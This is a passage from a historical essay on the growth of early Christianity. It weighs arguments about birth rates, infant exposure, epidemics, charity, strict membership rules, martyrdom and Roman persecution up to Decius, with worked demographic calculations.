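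One per cent a year is also close to the most that births could add, and a mainly urban movement would have struggled to reach it. Astral Codex Ten points out that villagers kept moving into towns to replace the people who died there. If births added half a per cent a year, they would turn 1,000 people into fewer than 4,000 by the year 300, and conversion would have to add about 2.9 per cent a year.

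Astral Codex Ten also calculates that, without converts, Christians would have needed almost three times as many surviving children as pagans to grow by 40 per cent a decade, assuming a thirty-year generation. Only a third to a half of Romans lived long enough to have children, so a woman needed four to six births to keep the population level. Almost three times as many survivors would mean roughly eleven to sixteen births per Christian woman, which rules out births as the main cause of growth. Even Hopkins's 1 per cent a year would require about a third more surviving children in each generation, through more births or fewer infant deaths.

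### Unwanted daughters

Stark thought more Christians survived because they rejected infanticide and abortion. In *Reconstructing the Rise of Christianity* (1995), he argues that pagans of all classes commonly abandoned newborns, especially girls, and that abortion killed many women because the methods were so dangerous. Christians, like Jews, forbade both. The Didache, a church manual from perhaps about AD 90, forbids killing a child by abortion or after birth. Athenagoras, in his second-century defence of Christianity, calls both murder.

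The most famous evidence of pagans abandoning newborns is a papyrus letter of 1 BCE from a man named Hilarion, in Alexandria, to his pregnant wife, Alis. He asks her to take good care of their baby son, promises to send money and tells her not to worry. If she gives birth before he gets home, he writes, "if it is a boy keep it, if a girl discard it." His casual tone suggests that he didn't expect her to be shocked or to argue. We can't know from one letter how many fathers gave the same instruction, or what Alis did.

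To show how common the practice was, Stark relies on the historian J. C. Russell's 1958 estimates of 131 men for every 100 women in the city of Rome and 140 in Italy, Asia Minor and North Africa. He also cites the historian Cassius Dio, who wrote of a shortage of women, and a reconstruction of 600 families from inscriptions at Delphi. Only six of those families had raised more than one daughter. None of this evidence is a population count. Families had less reason to put a daughter's name on stone than a son's, and Dio was writing about the well-born in the time of Augustus.

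The closest thing to a count of men and women comes from Egypt, where householders filed census returns. In a note on the age structure of ancient populations, Hopkins cites a ratio from these returns of about 108 men to 100 women. The ratio bears directly on Stark's case, though Hopkins doesn't use it against him, and it comes from the province where Hilarion wrote his letter. Householders may have left some women out, in which case the true ratio was closer to equal.

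The choice of ratio largely decides how much Christians could have gained. About 105 boys are born for every 100 girls. Suppose that pagans reared all their boys, that the two sexes otherwise died at the same rate, and that Christians reared every child and had as many births per woman as pagans did. If the pagan population stayed level, each ratio then implies a certain share of missing girls and a certain Christian advantage:

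| Pagan men per 100 women | Girls not reared | Extra Christian mothers per generation | Yearly growth | 1,000 people in 40 become, by 300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 140 | 25 per cent | 33 per cent | 0.96 per cent | 12,000 |
| 131 | 20 per cent | 25 per cent | 0.74 per cent | 6,800 |
| 108 | 3 per cent | 3 per cent | 0.09 per cent | 1,300 |

Russell's highest ratio gives almost all of Hopkins's 1 per cent, while the Egyptian ratio gives almost none. The high ratios are also hard to reconcile with Stark's description of pagans as reluctant to have children. A population that loses a quarter of its girls needs a third more births to stay level, which raises Astral Codex Ten's four to six children per woman to something like five to eight. Most of the complaints about childlessness concern the Roman upper class, whom Augustus penalised for staying single and rewarded for having three children,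 so they are little evidence of how many children peasants had.

Many exposed babies also survived because other people picked them up and raised them, often as slaves. Girls raised this way could still have children, so counting every exposed girl as a death overstates the pagan loss.

### Did Christians follow the rules?

Hopkins mainly objects that Stark "too readily equates prescription with performance" and treats single cases as general patterns. Athenagoras was defending Christians against accusations of murder, so he had good reason to present the rule as universal practice. Early in the fourth century, bishops meeting at Elvira in Spain set penalties for women who conceived in adultery and then killed the child, which suggests that some Christians did this.

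In *Gender, Theory, and The Rise of Christianity* (*Journal of Early Christian Studies*, 1998), Elizabeth Castelli also challenged Stark's treatment of women and his use of theory.

A woman who wanted to keep the rule might not have been free to, because the father in a Roman household decided whether to rear a newborn, as Hilarion took for granted. A Christian woman with a pagan husband could plead for her daughter but couldn't overrule him, and Stark thinks such marriages were common.

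Some Christian customs must have lowered the birth rate. Stark notes that pagan widows were pressed hard to remarry, while Christians respected widowhood and mildly discouraged a second marriage. He counts this as a gain in women's status, which it may well have been. Hopkins estimates that about half of those alive at fifteen were dead by fifty, so many women were widowed while they could still have children. Those who stayed single, with the church's support if they were poor, had no more children, and some Christians chose never to marry at all. Nobody knows whether these losses outweighed the gains from sparing infants.

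### More women than men?

The other half of Stark's argument is that more women than men joined. A group with more women can have more births per member, and Christian women who married outsiders might convert their husbands, though that would be growth by conversion, not births. Stark reports that Paul greeted 15 women and 18 men at Rome, and reasons that if men were more likely to be prominent, women must have been the majority among ordinary members. He also uses an inventory that officials made in 303 when they confiscated a church's property at Cirta in North Africa, which lists 82 women's tunics and 16 men's.

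The tunics are weaker evidence of a female majority than they seem. The church was holding them for the needy, among whom widows were prominent, so they may reflect who received clothes rather than the whole membership. Paul's greetings name more men than women, so deriving a female majority from them requires assuming how much women were under-represented.

Stark then calculated how quickly women would come to outnumber men. He assumed equal numbers at the start, growth of 30 per cent a decade through conversion alone, and two female converts for every male one. After fifty years the group would be 62 per cent female, or 64 per cent if it grew by 40 per cent a decade. For simplicity, he set births equal to deaths. But about half of all babies are boys, so each new generation moves the ratio back towards equality.

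Hopkins says Stark miscalculated the share of women by leaving out children. He finds that even if three women converted for every man, women would make up 67 per cent of adults but only 60 per cent of the community once children are included. With Stark's ratio of two to one, the same reasoning gives about 57 per cent. Hopkins concludes that recruitment wasn't as lopsided as three to one, because a congregation of seventy would then have had thirteen men, twenty-seven women and thirty children, which he thinks would have caused difficulties.

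There is some evidence that Christian women outnumbered Christian men. The bishops at Elvira forbade parents to marry Christian girls to pagans, however many girls there were, which suggests that some Spanish congregations had trouble finding Christian husbands for them. But the bishops were also trying to stop the marriages that Stark thinks brought husbands into the church. Hopkins points out that a lasting imbalance becomes less likely the more a religion grows through its own children, so the high birth rate Stark proposes would have gradually removed the surplus of women.

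### The epidemics of 165 and 249

About 165, soldiers returning from a war in Mesopotamia brought an epidemic into the empire. Galen, who saw many cases, described fever and a dark rash, and many historians think it was smallpox. Another disease, which nobody has securely identified, broke out about 249 and returned in waves for some twenty years. Historians call it the Plague of Cyprian, after the bishop of Carthage who described its diarrhoea, vomiting, bloodshot eyes and loss of limbs.

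Scholars disagree widely about how many people died in the epidemic of 165. J. F. Gilliam argued in 1961 that it killed perhaps 1 or 2 per cent of the population. R. P. Duncan-Jones argued in 1996 for a much heavier toll, because dated documents, inscriptions and public building declined in several regions at about that time. Kyle Harper, in *The Fate of Rome* (2017), estimated 7 or 8 million deaths, about a tenth of the empire's population. Tax lists from some Egyptian villages record steep losses of taxpayers, but people also fled to escape taxes, and villages that suffered such losses are not representative of the whole empire.

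Dionysius, bishop of Alexandria, gives the most striking figure for the epidemic of 249. He wrote that his city's food lists now had fewer people aged 14 to 80 than they had once had aged 40 to 70. Harper calculated that this implies the population fell by about three-fifths. But Dionysius was lamenting, and in the same letter he describes street fighting that must have killed some people and driven others away. In 2018 John Haldon and several colleagues replied that Harper had relied too heavily on such evidence. Severe local outbreaks seem certain, but the empire-wide death rate of 30 per cent in Stark's example is at the high end of what historians have proposed.

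### Who nursed the sick

Dionysius also supplied Stark's best evidence that Christians behaved differently. In an Easter letter that Eusebius copied, he says that most Christians in Alexandria nursed the sick without thought of danger, while pagans pushed sufferers into the road before they were dead. Cyprian told his congregation that the plague tested whether the healthy would care for the sick and whether masters would pity their sick slaves. His biographer Pontius adds that he urged them to help pagans too.

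Astral Codex Ten quotes a medical claim that nursing without any medicine might cut deaths by two-thirds or more. This is more plausible than it sounds, since a feverish person alone in a tenement could die because no one was there to fetch water. But nursing also spreads infection. Suppose that, without nursing, 40 per cent of a group fall ill and three-quarters of them die, so 30 per cent of the group die. If nursing cuts deaths among the sick by two-thirds but doubles the number who fall ill, 20 per cent of the group still die.

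The bishops' words suggest something like this happened. Dionysius says "the best of our brothers," including presbyters and deacons, died from nursing the sick. Cyprian had to comfort Christians who were upset that the disease attacked them as it did pagans. He was conceding an awkward fact that his audience could see for themselves, which makes it better evidence than Dionysius's contrast between Christians and pagans, whom he portrays as heartless. But Cyprian did not count the dead, and his congregation could have missed a moderate difference in death rates.

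Pagans nursed people too. To show how they behaved in an epidemic, Stark uses Thucydides' account of the plague at Athens, which struck about six centuries before the outbreak of 165. Thucydides describes people dying alone, but he also says that some visited sick friends out of a sense of honour and died as a result, and that people who had recovered looked after others.

### Forty Christians in a city of 10,000

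In his 1996 book Stark imagined a city of 10,000 people, 40 of them Christians, or one Christian to 249 pagans. An epidemic kills 10 per cent of the Christians and 30 per cent of everyone else. That leaves 36 Christians and 6,972 pagans, or one to 194, so Christians are now a larger share of the city.

The ratio has improved by a factor of 0.9/0.7, or about 1.29. At the usual 3.4 per cent a year, ordinary growth would have done the same in about seven and a half years:

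ln(0.9 / 0.7) / ln(1.034) ≈ 7.5

The 30 per cent is disputed, and the 10 per cent is an assumption that rests on the general claim about nursing. No record of deaths in any congregation survives to test it. Other assumptions give these results for the same city:

| Christians who die | Others who die | Ratio afterwards | Years of normal growth gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 per cent | 30 per cent | 1 to 194 | 7.5 |
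| 20 per cent | 30 per cent | 1 to 218 | 4 |
| 30 per cent | 30 per cent | 1 to 249 | 0 |
| 3.3 per cent | 10 per cent | 1 to 232 | 2 |

If both epidemics went as Stark supposed, they put Christian growth about fifteen years ahead. If Christians were 10 per cent of the population in 300, then without the epidemics they would have been about 6 per cent that year and reached 10 per cent around 315. If the disease struck Christians as hard as pagans, as Cyprian's congregation believed, the epidemics added almost nothing.

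Stark claimed a larger effect than this. By Astral Codex Ten's account, he thought the ratio of Christians to pagans could almost double in an epidemic once conversions were added to survival. Two doublings make a fourfold gain, which Astral Codex Ten dismisses as a small part of the total increase. That is a little harsh, since a fourfold gain is the difference between 1.5 million Christians in 300 and 6 million. But even on Stark's own death rates, survival accounts for only a factor of 1.29 in each doubling. The remaining factor of about 1.55 would have to come from pagans who converted afterwards because Christians had nursed them or because their pagan friends had died. In a city with 36 surviving Christians, that means about twenty extra converts. Neither Dionysius nor Cyprian gives any figure for such conversions.

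## Did charity and strict demands make congregations stronger?

Congregations fed, housed and buried people all year, and nursing the sick during an epidemic was an extension of this work. They also asked a lot of anyone who wanted to belong, and some economists and sociologists think these demands explain why the help was so good.

### What members received

Justin describes the collection at Rome in the middle of the second century. After the Sunday meeting, members who could afford it gave what they liked, and the head of the congregation spent it on orphans, widows, the sick, prisoners and visiting strangers. Some forty years later, Tertullian describes a voluntary monthly gift in Carthage. It paid for food and burials for the poor and supported orphans, housebound old people, shipwrecked sailors and Christians whom the authorities had sent to prison or the mines.

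Both were writing defences of Christianity, but the church at Rome did support 1,500 widows and beggars in 251. About two years later, Cyprian's church sent 100,000 sesterces to ransom Christians whom raiders had carried off in Numidia, the inland region west of Carthage.

Help like this attracts people who mainly want the help. The First Letter to Timothy limits the roll of widows to women over sixty with a record of good works, and tells families to support their own widows first. The Didache lets a traveller stay two or three days before he must work, and it warns against people who trade on Christ's name. Lucian of Samosata, a pagan satirist, wrote that Peregrinus lived comfortably in prison on gifts from Christians, and claimed that any swindler could quickly get rich among them. Economists use the term "free riders" for members who take a group's benefits and contribute little.

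### Civic giving and private clubs

Rich pagans gave away large sums too. Pliny, the governor who executed Christians, gave half a million sesterces to feed children in his home town, Comum. Other donors paid for baths, games and public banquets. But they usually gave to fellow citizens, and the poor didn't get a larger share for being poor. At banquets, town councillors often received more than ordinary people. Under Augustus, about 200,000 male citizens received Rome's free grain, whether or not they were poor, and a foreigner's widow had no claim to it.

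Private associations came closer to what churches offered. The rules of a burial club at Lanuvium, south of Rome, survive in an inscription from AD 136. A new member paid 100 sesterces and a jar of good wine, then 15 sesterces a year in monthly instalments. When a member died, the club paid 300 sesterces for the funeral, more than a member paid in over the first thirteen years. The club admitted slaves, and if an owner refused to hand over a slave's body, the members held the funeral with an effigy.

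People could get a decent burial through the burial club without becoming Christians, but the very poor could not have paid its entrance fee, and members who fell behind on their dues lost their claim. The club also paid nothing to a member's widow. A church charged no fee and helped with more kinds of trouble, and a Christian who moved to another city could expect help there too.

### The emperor Julian's complaint

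The best-known outside witness to Christian charity is the emperor Julian, who grew up a Christian, turned to the old gods and tried to revive their worship. In a letter of about 362 to Arsacius, the chief pagan priest of Galatia in Asia Minor, he attributes the spread of "atheism", his word for Christianity, to Christians' kindness to strangers, care for graves and "pretended holiness". He finds it disgraceful that no Jew has to beg and that Christians "support not only their own poor but ours as well".

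Julian ordered hostels in every city and assigned Galatia 30,000 modii of grain a year, a fifth of it for poor people who served the priests and the rest for strangers and beggars. At the five modii a month that Rome gave each citizen on its grain list, this was enough for 500 people in the whole province, a third of the number the church at Rome had supported a century earlier. He also wanted to copy Christian strictness. Priests were to stay out of theatres and taverns, and Arsacius was to dismiss any who let their wives, children or servants neglect the gods.

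Julian's letter to Arsacius may not be genuine. It survives only because Sozomen, a fifth-century Christian historian, copied it, and *Deux fausses lettres de Julien l'Apostat*, a 2002 article in the journal *Vigiliae Christianae*, classes it as a forgery. But even if Julian didn't write it, he thought charity won converts. He makes much the same complaint in the *Fragment of a Letter to a Priest*, which survives in a manuscript among his own works. He writes there that Christians took up philanthropy when they saw pagan priests neglecting the poor, and he compares their shared meals to the cake kidnappers use to lure children onto ships and sell them as slaves.

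Julian was trying to shame lazy pagan priests, which gave him a reason to exaggerate Christian charity. He was also describing churches that had enjoyed fifty years of imperial favour. Athanasius, bishop of Alexandria, mentions grain that Constantine had given for widows in Egypt and Libya. In a letter about Edessa, Julian accuses the city's Arian church of insolence "bred by their wealth" and mockingly reminds its members that their law tells them to sell all they have and give to the poor. None of this is good evidence for the second century, when congregations met in private houses and relied on small gifts.

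Judaism is a difficult case for the view that charity explains Christianity's growth. By Julian's account, Jews looked after their poor at least as well as Christians did, but nobody claims that Judaism also grew several thousandfold in the same centuries. Charity probably helped keep people in the church and made it attractive to those already in contact with it.

### What members gave up

Besides giving up sacrifice and the festivals, a convert could lose a livelihood. Under the third-century church manual that sets three years of instruction before baptism, brothel-keepers, gladiators, charioteers, actors and pagan priests had to quit their work or be turned away. Soldiers had to refuse to execute anyone. Schoolteachers, whose lessons were full of stories about the gods, were advised to stop teaching but could carry on if they had no other trade. During their instruction, candidates could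 listen to the teaching but not share the sacred meal.

Christianity demanded more of husbands than Roman law, which did not count a married man's sex with slaves or prostitutes as adultery. Astral Codex Ten notes that Christians applied the ban on adultery to men as well, and condemned birth control and sex between men. Congregations also expected members to give money, although Tertullian insists that nobody was forced to.

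Charity made some of these demands easier to bear. When Cyprian ruled that the drama teacher had to stop teaching, he added that the local church should feed him, or, if it was too poor, that the church at Carthage would. A congregation that could not support him would have found the rule much harder to enforce.

### How a costly rule can pay

The economist Laurence Iannaccone (1992), in *Sacrifice and Stigma*, asked why groups with strange and apparently wasteful rules often do well. He treated religion as a club good, a benefit that members produce together and can keep from outsiders. Lively meetings and reliable visits to the sick depend on what other members put in. A church cannot measure devotion, but it can see whether someone went to a festival. A rule against going drives away people who only wanted the benefits. It also leaves the remaining members fewer other ways to spend their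 time, so they put more into the group. Iannaccone wrote in a 1994 essay on strict churches that potential members must "participate fully or not at all" (quoted in Everyday Sociology Blog, *Strict vs. Lax Churches*, 2008).

Suppose a congregation has 40 committed members who each contribute 10 and 60 half-hearted members who each contribute 1, and a strict rule drives off all the half-hearted members.

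| | Before the rule | After the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Members | 100 | 40 |
| Total contributed | 460 | 400 |
| Average per member | 4.6 | 10 |

If each member's benefit equals the average contribution, the committed members gain 5.4 each, so the rule leaves them better off if its burden on each of them is less than that. But if the benefit depends on total contributions, as it does when the congregation rents a hall, the rule does harm because the total falls by 60.

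The rule also has to keep the half-hearted out. One of them who slipped back in among the 40 would receive about 9.8 and contribute 1, a net gain of 8.8. So the burden of the rule must be more than 8.8 for a half-hearted person and less than 5.4 for a committed one, which is possible only if the same rule is harder on the half-hearted. A ban on sacrificing to the gods fits this well. A man who thought the gods were demons lost his neighbours' goodwill by obeying it, but a man who still half believed in them also had to worry about what they would do to him.

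Some modern evidence supports the theory, though little of it is strong. *Endogenous Group Formation via Unproductive Costs* (Aimone, Iannaccone and colleagues, 2010) reports an experiment in which people played a game about contributing to a common pot. Players could show that they were willing to give up part of their private earning power. The sacrifice produced nothing, but it helped groups form and reduced free riding.

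*Why Churches Need Free-riders* (McBride 2014) reports American survey data from 1987 to 1989 showing that members of strict churches gave an average of 839 dollars a year, or 3.4 per cent of their income. Members of other Protestant churches and Unitarians gave 473 dollars, or 2.2 per cent. The pattern is uneven, since the 29 Jehovah's Witnesses in the sample gave less than the Presbyterians. People also choose their churches, so those who joined strict ones may have been generous already.

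### Martyrdom as a signal

Stark applied the theory to martyrs in his 1996 book. Nobody can check a promise of eternal life, so people judge it partly by how much the believers seem to trust it. Someone who accepts death when burning a pinch of incense would bring release is a much more convincing witness than a priest who lives well from his religion. Martyrdom is therefore a credible signal, meaning that a pretender would lose far more than he gained by sending it. A congregation needed only a few martyrs for this to work, because everyone else could hear about them. *Why Strict Churches Thrive* (2014), a blog post that applies Iannaccone's theory to the early church, argues that the benefits of membership outweighed its demands, even with the risk of martyrdom.

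Justin says something similar about himself. As a follower of Plato he had heard the slanders about Christians, but when he saw them facing death without fear he decided that they couldn't be living wickedly. Elsewhere he credits his conversion to an old man he met by the sea and to the Hebrew prophets, so it is unclear how much the martyrs influenced him.

Julian, by contrast, thought that evil demons drove Christians to seek death in the belief that they would fly up to heaven. A martyr's death is good evidence of sincerity, but it does not show that the belief is true, and a hostile observer could take it for madness. Martyrdom probably had the most effect on people who already knew some Christians and wondered whether they meant what they said, especially other members of the congregation.

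Church leaders also set limits on martyrdom. The account of the death of Polycarp, the second-century bishop of Smyrna, describes how a man named Quintus gave himself up to the authorities, then lost his nerve when he saw the wild beasts and sacrificed to the gods. It concludes that Christians should not volunteer. Volunteers who gave in made Christian commitment look weak, and when a volunteer did die, the congregation lost one of its most committed members.

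### How exclusivity drained other cults

Ehrman, building on MacMullen, argues that exclusivity hurt the other cults directly. If a hundred pagans listen to two speakers, one for Asclepius and one for Christ, and each speaker wins fifty, the new devotees of Asclepius go on worshipping all their other gods, but the new Christians stop. Paganism has lost fifty worshippers and gained none, because the new devotees of Asclepius were already pagans. Each Christian convert was a loss to every rival cult, including those the Christians had never competed with.

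The same applies to money. Someone who splits 60 sesterces a year equally among six cults gives each 10. If he becomes a Christian and keeps spending the same amount, his church gets all 60, six times what any one cult received.

The argument from exclusivity better explains why the old cults shrank as Christianity grew than why Christianity grew. Exclusivity made conversion more demanding, so it should have put people off, and Judaism was just as exclusive without emptying the temples. Exclusivity alone is not enough, and Ehrman pairs it with the Christians' wish to convert everyone.

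It also depends on Christians keeping the rule against sacrificing to other gods. Hopkins writes of an exclusivism "idealised or practised", and practice could fall far short of the ideal. In his town with thirty strict Christians and thirty who also sacrificed, the temples lost only the thirty strict ones.

### How strict were the congregations?

Christian writers often complained that members ignored the rules. Paul told Christians at Corinth to stop dining in temples. Tertullian said that Christians exchanged presents at Saturnalia and the New Year, and that more Christian doors than pagan ones had lamps and laurel. He also argued against Christians who pointed out that the Bible does not forbid going to the games. He was a harsh judge and may have exaggerated, but he is unlikely to have written whole works against habits Christians did not have.

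Some people left. Several of those brought before Pliny said they had given up Christianity three years earlier, others many years earlier, and a few as long as twenty years earlier. Hopkins assumes that membership of a voluntary group fluctuates.

Bishops also relaxed the rules. A hostile Roman writer, usually identified as Hippolytus, accuses Callistus, bishop of Rome from about 217, of attracting crowds by forgiving sexual sins. After the persecution of 250, a synod at Carthage decided that Christians who had bought certificates of sacrifice without sacrificing could return once their cases had been examined, while those who had sacrificed faced long penance. Within two years or so, expecting another persecution, the bishops readmitted all who had been doing penance. In the early fourth century, bishops meeting at Elvira in Spain told Christians serving as a town's chief magistrate to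 stay away from church for their year of office. They let Christians who had worn a pagan priest's crown without sacrificing return to communion after two years.

Much of this fits McBride's version of the theory better than Iannaccone's. McBride notes that strict churches today keep many free riders. Nearly 8 million Jehovah's Witnesses preach from door to door, and about as many people attend meetings without preaching. Mormon bishops send visitors to members who contribute little. McBride argues that a church has to let some people benefit before they contribute, because commitment grows with exposure, and that strict rules mainly screen out people who would never start contributing. *Examining megachurch growth* (von der Ruhr and Daniels, 2012) describes a similar pattern in very large American churches, which expect little of newcomers and ask more of them once they feel at home.

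The period of instruction before baptism did much the same, since it let people attend for years before they faced the full demands. In the example above, if 3 per cent of the 60 half-hearted members became committed each year, the committed core would grow from 40 to about 56 in ten years, which is almost exactly the 40 per cent growth that Stark's curve requires. The congregation that drove the 60 away would have to recruit those 16 people from elsewhere.

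McBride's version also better explains charity to outsiders. If Christians fed the pagan poor, their charity was not strictly a club good, because it went to people who had given up nothing. It could still have been an investment, and Julian clearly thought it was.

### Strictness and size

Berkley Center's *Small Religious Sects Are Weird* discusses Adam Smith's eighteenth-century observation that the morals of small sects were "disagreeably rigorous and unsocial". He thought a poor man in a large city could behave as he liked because nobody knew him, but once he joined a small sect the other members watched him. On this view, sects are strict because they are small. Everyone in a house church of seventy would know who had gone to the games, but nobody could keep track in a congregation of several thousand, like Cyprian's.

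The timing fits Smith at least as well as Iannaccone. The best-attested relaxations of the rules come in the third and early fourth centuries, when churches were getting large. If strictness had been driving growth, growth should have slowed as the rules loosened, but on Stark's curve it stayed at 40 per cent a decade and on Harnack's account it sped up. Neither growth estimate is solid enough to settle the matter, and earlier congregations may not have been much stricter in practice, as Corinth shows. Still, there is no sign that the church lost members because of leniency.

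Modern surveys find a link between strictness and growth, but *Salience and congregational growth*, a study of American congregations surveyed in 2000, found that prohibitions affected a church's growth only when they concerned matters important in its own tradition. For early Christians that would mean the ban on sacrifice, which set them apart from everyone except the Jews. A rule about laurel on doorposts would have mattered much less, and bishops could leave it unenforced.

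Strictness can also go too far. Kelley, who started the modern debate in 1972, thought a stricter church was always a stronger one, but Iannaccone expected diminishing returns. Makowsky's *A Theory of Liberal Churches* (2010) adds that heavy demands raise contributions but also screen out people with more to give, so moderate groups can end up dominant. Town councillors who had to preside at pagan sacrifices were such people, and Elvira's compromises look designed to keep them.

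The Unification Church, which Stark studied in its early days, is a modern example of a demanding group that stayed small. In *The Market for Martyrs*, Iannaccone (2006) reports that fewer than one in 200 people who visited one of its centres were still in the movement two years later, and that it never had more than a few thousand full-time members in the United States. He doesn't attribute this to strictness. At that rate, an early Christian congregation of seventy that needed two or three recruits a year would have had to attract 400 to 600 new visitors annually, which is hard to imagine for a group meeting in someone's house.

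According to Tertullian, the second-century followers of Marcion, whom other Christians condemned as a heretic, baptised only people who gave up sex. If every follower had done so, the group could have grown only by conversion. Married followers could remain unbaptised, which must have reduced the effect. Marcion's churches spread widely, but they never became as large as the churches that baptised married couples.

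The closest thing to a direct test came after 250, when Novatian, Cornelius's rival at Rome, refused to readmit Christians who had sacrificed. His supporters formed a separate church with the same beliefs and stricter discipline. *Economics of Religious Communities*, a recent theoretical model, predicts this sort of split, since discrimination against all members makes a community stricter and a growing share of highly committed members can break it apart. Novatian's church had bishops in many cities and lasted for centuries, so strictness evidently helped it survive. But it stayed much smaller than the church that took people back, perhaps partly because other bishops refused to recognise it and imperial money later went to its rival. The Donatists became as large as their opponents in much of North Africa, but they demanded purity chiefly of their clergy and little extra of ordinary members.

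## Why did Roman persecution fail?

Roman officials executed Christians on and off for about two and a half centuries, yet there were far more Christians at the end than at the beginning. For most of that time, no emperor was trying to eliminate them. In *Christian Persecution in Antiquity*, Kinzig (2021) defines persecution as violence, or the threat of it, by officials against people because of their religion. This definition excludes street brawls and the everyday exclusion most Christians lived with. Between 64 and 311, emperors persecuted Christians across the whole empire for a total of about twelve years, or one year in twenty.

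| Period | Who acted | Whom or what they targeted | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | Nero, if Tacitus is right | Christians in the city of Rome | One episode |
| about 112–249 | Governors, usually after an accusation | Individuals | Scattered trials |
| 250–251 | Decius | Anyone who would not sacrifice | About a year |
| 257–260 | Valerian | Clergy, then also Christians of high rank | Three years |
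| 260–303 | Hardly anyone | A few soldiers | Over forty years of peace |
| 303–311 | Diocletian, Galerius and their colleagues | Churches, books and clergy, then everyone | Two years or so in most of the west, eight in the east |

### Nero, Trajan and the local trials

The historian Tacitus, writing about fifty years later, reports that Nero blamed Christians for the fire that destroyed much of Rome in July 64 and put a great many of them to death. Shaw (2015), in *The Myth of the Neronian Persecution*, doubts that this happened. He accepts that Tacitus probably wrote the passage, but it is the only source for the executions, and he thinks it reflects ideas from Tacitus's own day. Jones (2017), in *The Historicity of the Neronian Persecution*, replied that there was no reason to doubt Tacitus. Shaw (2018) conceded some of the criticisms but still called the persecution improbable. This open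 question matters little here, because even in Tacitus's account Nero wanted someone to blame for a fire in one city.

The first Roman policy on record is Trajan's. Pliny had made up his own procedure, executing people who insisted that they were Christians, except Roman citizens, whom he sent to Rome. Anyone who denied being a Christian, or claimed to have stopped, had to pray to the gods, offer incense and wine to the emperor's statue and curse Christ. Trajan approved, and added that governors should not search for Christians or accept anonymous accusations. Accused people who admitted to being Christians were to be executed, but anyone who worshipped the gods went free. Tertullian mocked this rule, asking why the state did not look for Christians if they were guilty, and why it punished them if they were innocent.

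In practice, a Christian was safe until someone accused him openly. Even then, unlike a murderer, he could escape punishment by burning some incense to show he had given up the offence.

Historians have long argued about what crime Christians had committed. History Today's *Why Early Christians Were Persecuted by the Romans* describes two older schools. One held that governors were using their general power to keep order, and the other inferred a specific law against Christians from a vague phrase of Tertullian's about Nero. G. E. M. de Ste. Croix argued in 1963 that no such law was needed. Man Without Qualities' *Why were the early Christians persecuted?* (2007) quotes him as saying that persecution took only a prosecutor, a charge of Christianity and a governor willing to punish it. Healy (2007), in *The Original Atheists*, quotes him as blaming persecution on the Christians' "total refusal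 to worship any god but their own", which Greeks called atheism. People who thought the gods protected their city had reason to fear neighbours who refused to worship them.

A. N. Sherwin-White, another Roman historian, replied that the real offence in the early trials was obstinacy, since Pliny had written that it deserved punishment by itself. But the accused were stubborn in calling themselves Christians, so the name must already have been a problem. Hopkins thinks both men were partly right, because de Ste. Croix identified the formal charge and Sherwin-White found part of the reason governors convicted.

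Because there was no law to enforce, whether Christians were persecuted depended on their neighbours and the governor. Around 212 the governor of Africa was trying Christians repeatedly, and at about the same time the governor of Arabia invited the Christian scholar Origen to lecture. In 235, people in Cappadocia, in eastern Asia Minor, blamed the Christians for a series of earthquakes, and the governor began a persecution. Many Christians escaped it by moving to a safer province.

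### Decius's order to sacrifice

Around the end of 249 Decius ordered everyone in the empire to sacrifice to the gods. *The Decree of Decius and the Religion of Empire* (Rives 1999) argues that persecution stopped being a local affair with this order. The text of the order is lost, but 47 certificates survive from Egypt, all from June and July 250, and they make the procedure fairly clear.

Under Decius's order to sacrifice, a commission of local officials watched each person make an offering, pour out some wine and eat some of the sacrificial meat, then signed the person's written statement. A 2025 review of Reinhard Selinger's *Decius. Ein roemischer Kaiser zwischen Tradition und Restauration* translates the statement of Aurelius Alexander, from the village of Theadelphia. He declares that he has "always been constant in sacrificing to the gods" and has now done it again. Two commissioners,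 Aurelius Serenus and Aurelius Hermas, signed that they had seen him do so on 21 June, about half a year after Decius gave the order. According to *Papyrus Rylands 112a*, the same two men had signed for a woman the day before, so they were evidently working their way through the village.

The certificates don't mention Christians, and Decius's order didn't require anyone to curse Christ, as Pliny had required of his suspects. Even Aurelia Ammonous, a priestess of the crocodile god Petesouchos, needed a certificate, and no official can have suspected her of Christianity. Rives reads the order as a new idea of what subjects owed the empire, because public worship had mostly been the business of each city and Decius made it a duty that every individual owed to Rome. Selinger thinks Decius was simply celebrating his accession, which he needed people to accept because he had taken the throne by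 force, and had no reason to expect anyone to object.

Eusebius, however, says Decius attacked the churches out of hatred for his predecessor, Philip, who was supposed to have been friendly to them. Eusebius seems to be contrasting a good emperor with a bad one to make a neat story. Fabian, bishop of Rome, was executed as early as January 250, which could mean that someone was targeting church leaders from the start, though a bishop was also the most conspicuous person who could refuse to sacrifice. The reviewer of Selinger's book wants historians to write "the so-called Decian persecution". That goes too far, because whatever Decius had intended, officials tortured and killed people for keeping a rule of their religion.

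Most Christians obeyed the emperor Decius's order to sacrifice. Dionysius of Alexandria writes that the city's more distinguished Christians, including some government employees, came forward one by one. In Carthage large numbers sacrificed willingly in front of the main temple. The bishop of Smyrna, one African bishop and two Spanish bishops also sacrificed. Relatives forced a woman named Bona through the ceremony. She shouted that they had done it, not she, and the authorities exiled her. Commissioners gave a little girl bread dipped in wine because she was too young to eat meat.

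Those who refused could face prison, torture, exile or the loss of their property, but the authorities seldom killed them. In Dionysius's letter, Kinzig counts fewer than twenty executions connected with Alexandria. The governor there released a boy of about fifteen who would not give in under torture. The pressure eased around the end of 250, and Decius died fighting the Goths in June 251.

### How the lapsed came back

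If Decius wanted Christians to take part in the empire's worship, he largely succeeded. But within two years most of that success was gone, because the Christians who had sacrificed wanted to return to church and the bishops let them.

Readmitting lapsed Christians was a messy process. The African church distinguished between those who had made the full sacrifice, those who had only burned incense and those who had bribed an official for a certificate. Confessors, Christians who had suffered for their faith and survived, gave out letters promising the lapsed forgiveness, in some cases apparently to anyone who asked. Several priests accepted the letters, but Cyprian saw them as a threat to the bishop's right to decide who belonged to the church. He had spent about fourteen months in hiding, which probably weakened his authority.

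In 251 the African bishops readmitted Christians who had bought certificates of sacrifice. Those who had actually sacrificed could receive communion only if they were dying, until the bishops readmitted the penitent among them in May 252. Half a century later Peter, bishop of Alexandria, set out a scale of penances. People who had sacrificed only after severe suffering got the shortest, forty days, while those who had gone along cheerfully and saw nothing wrong in it were given no fixed end.

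### Valerian, the long peace and Diocletian

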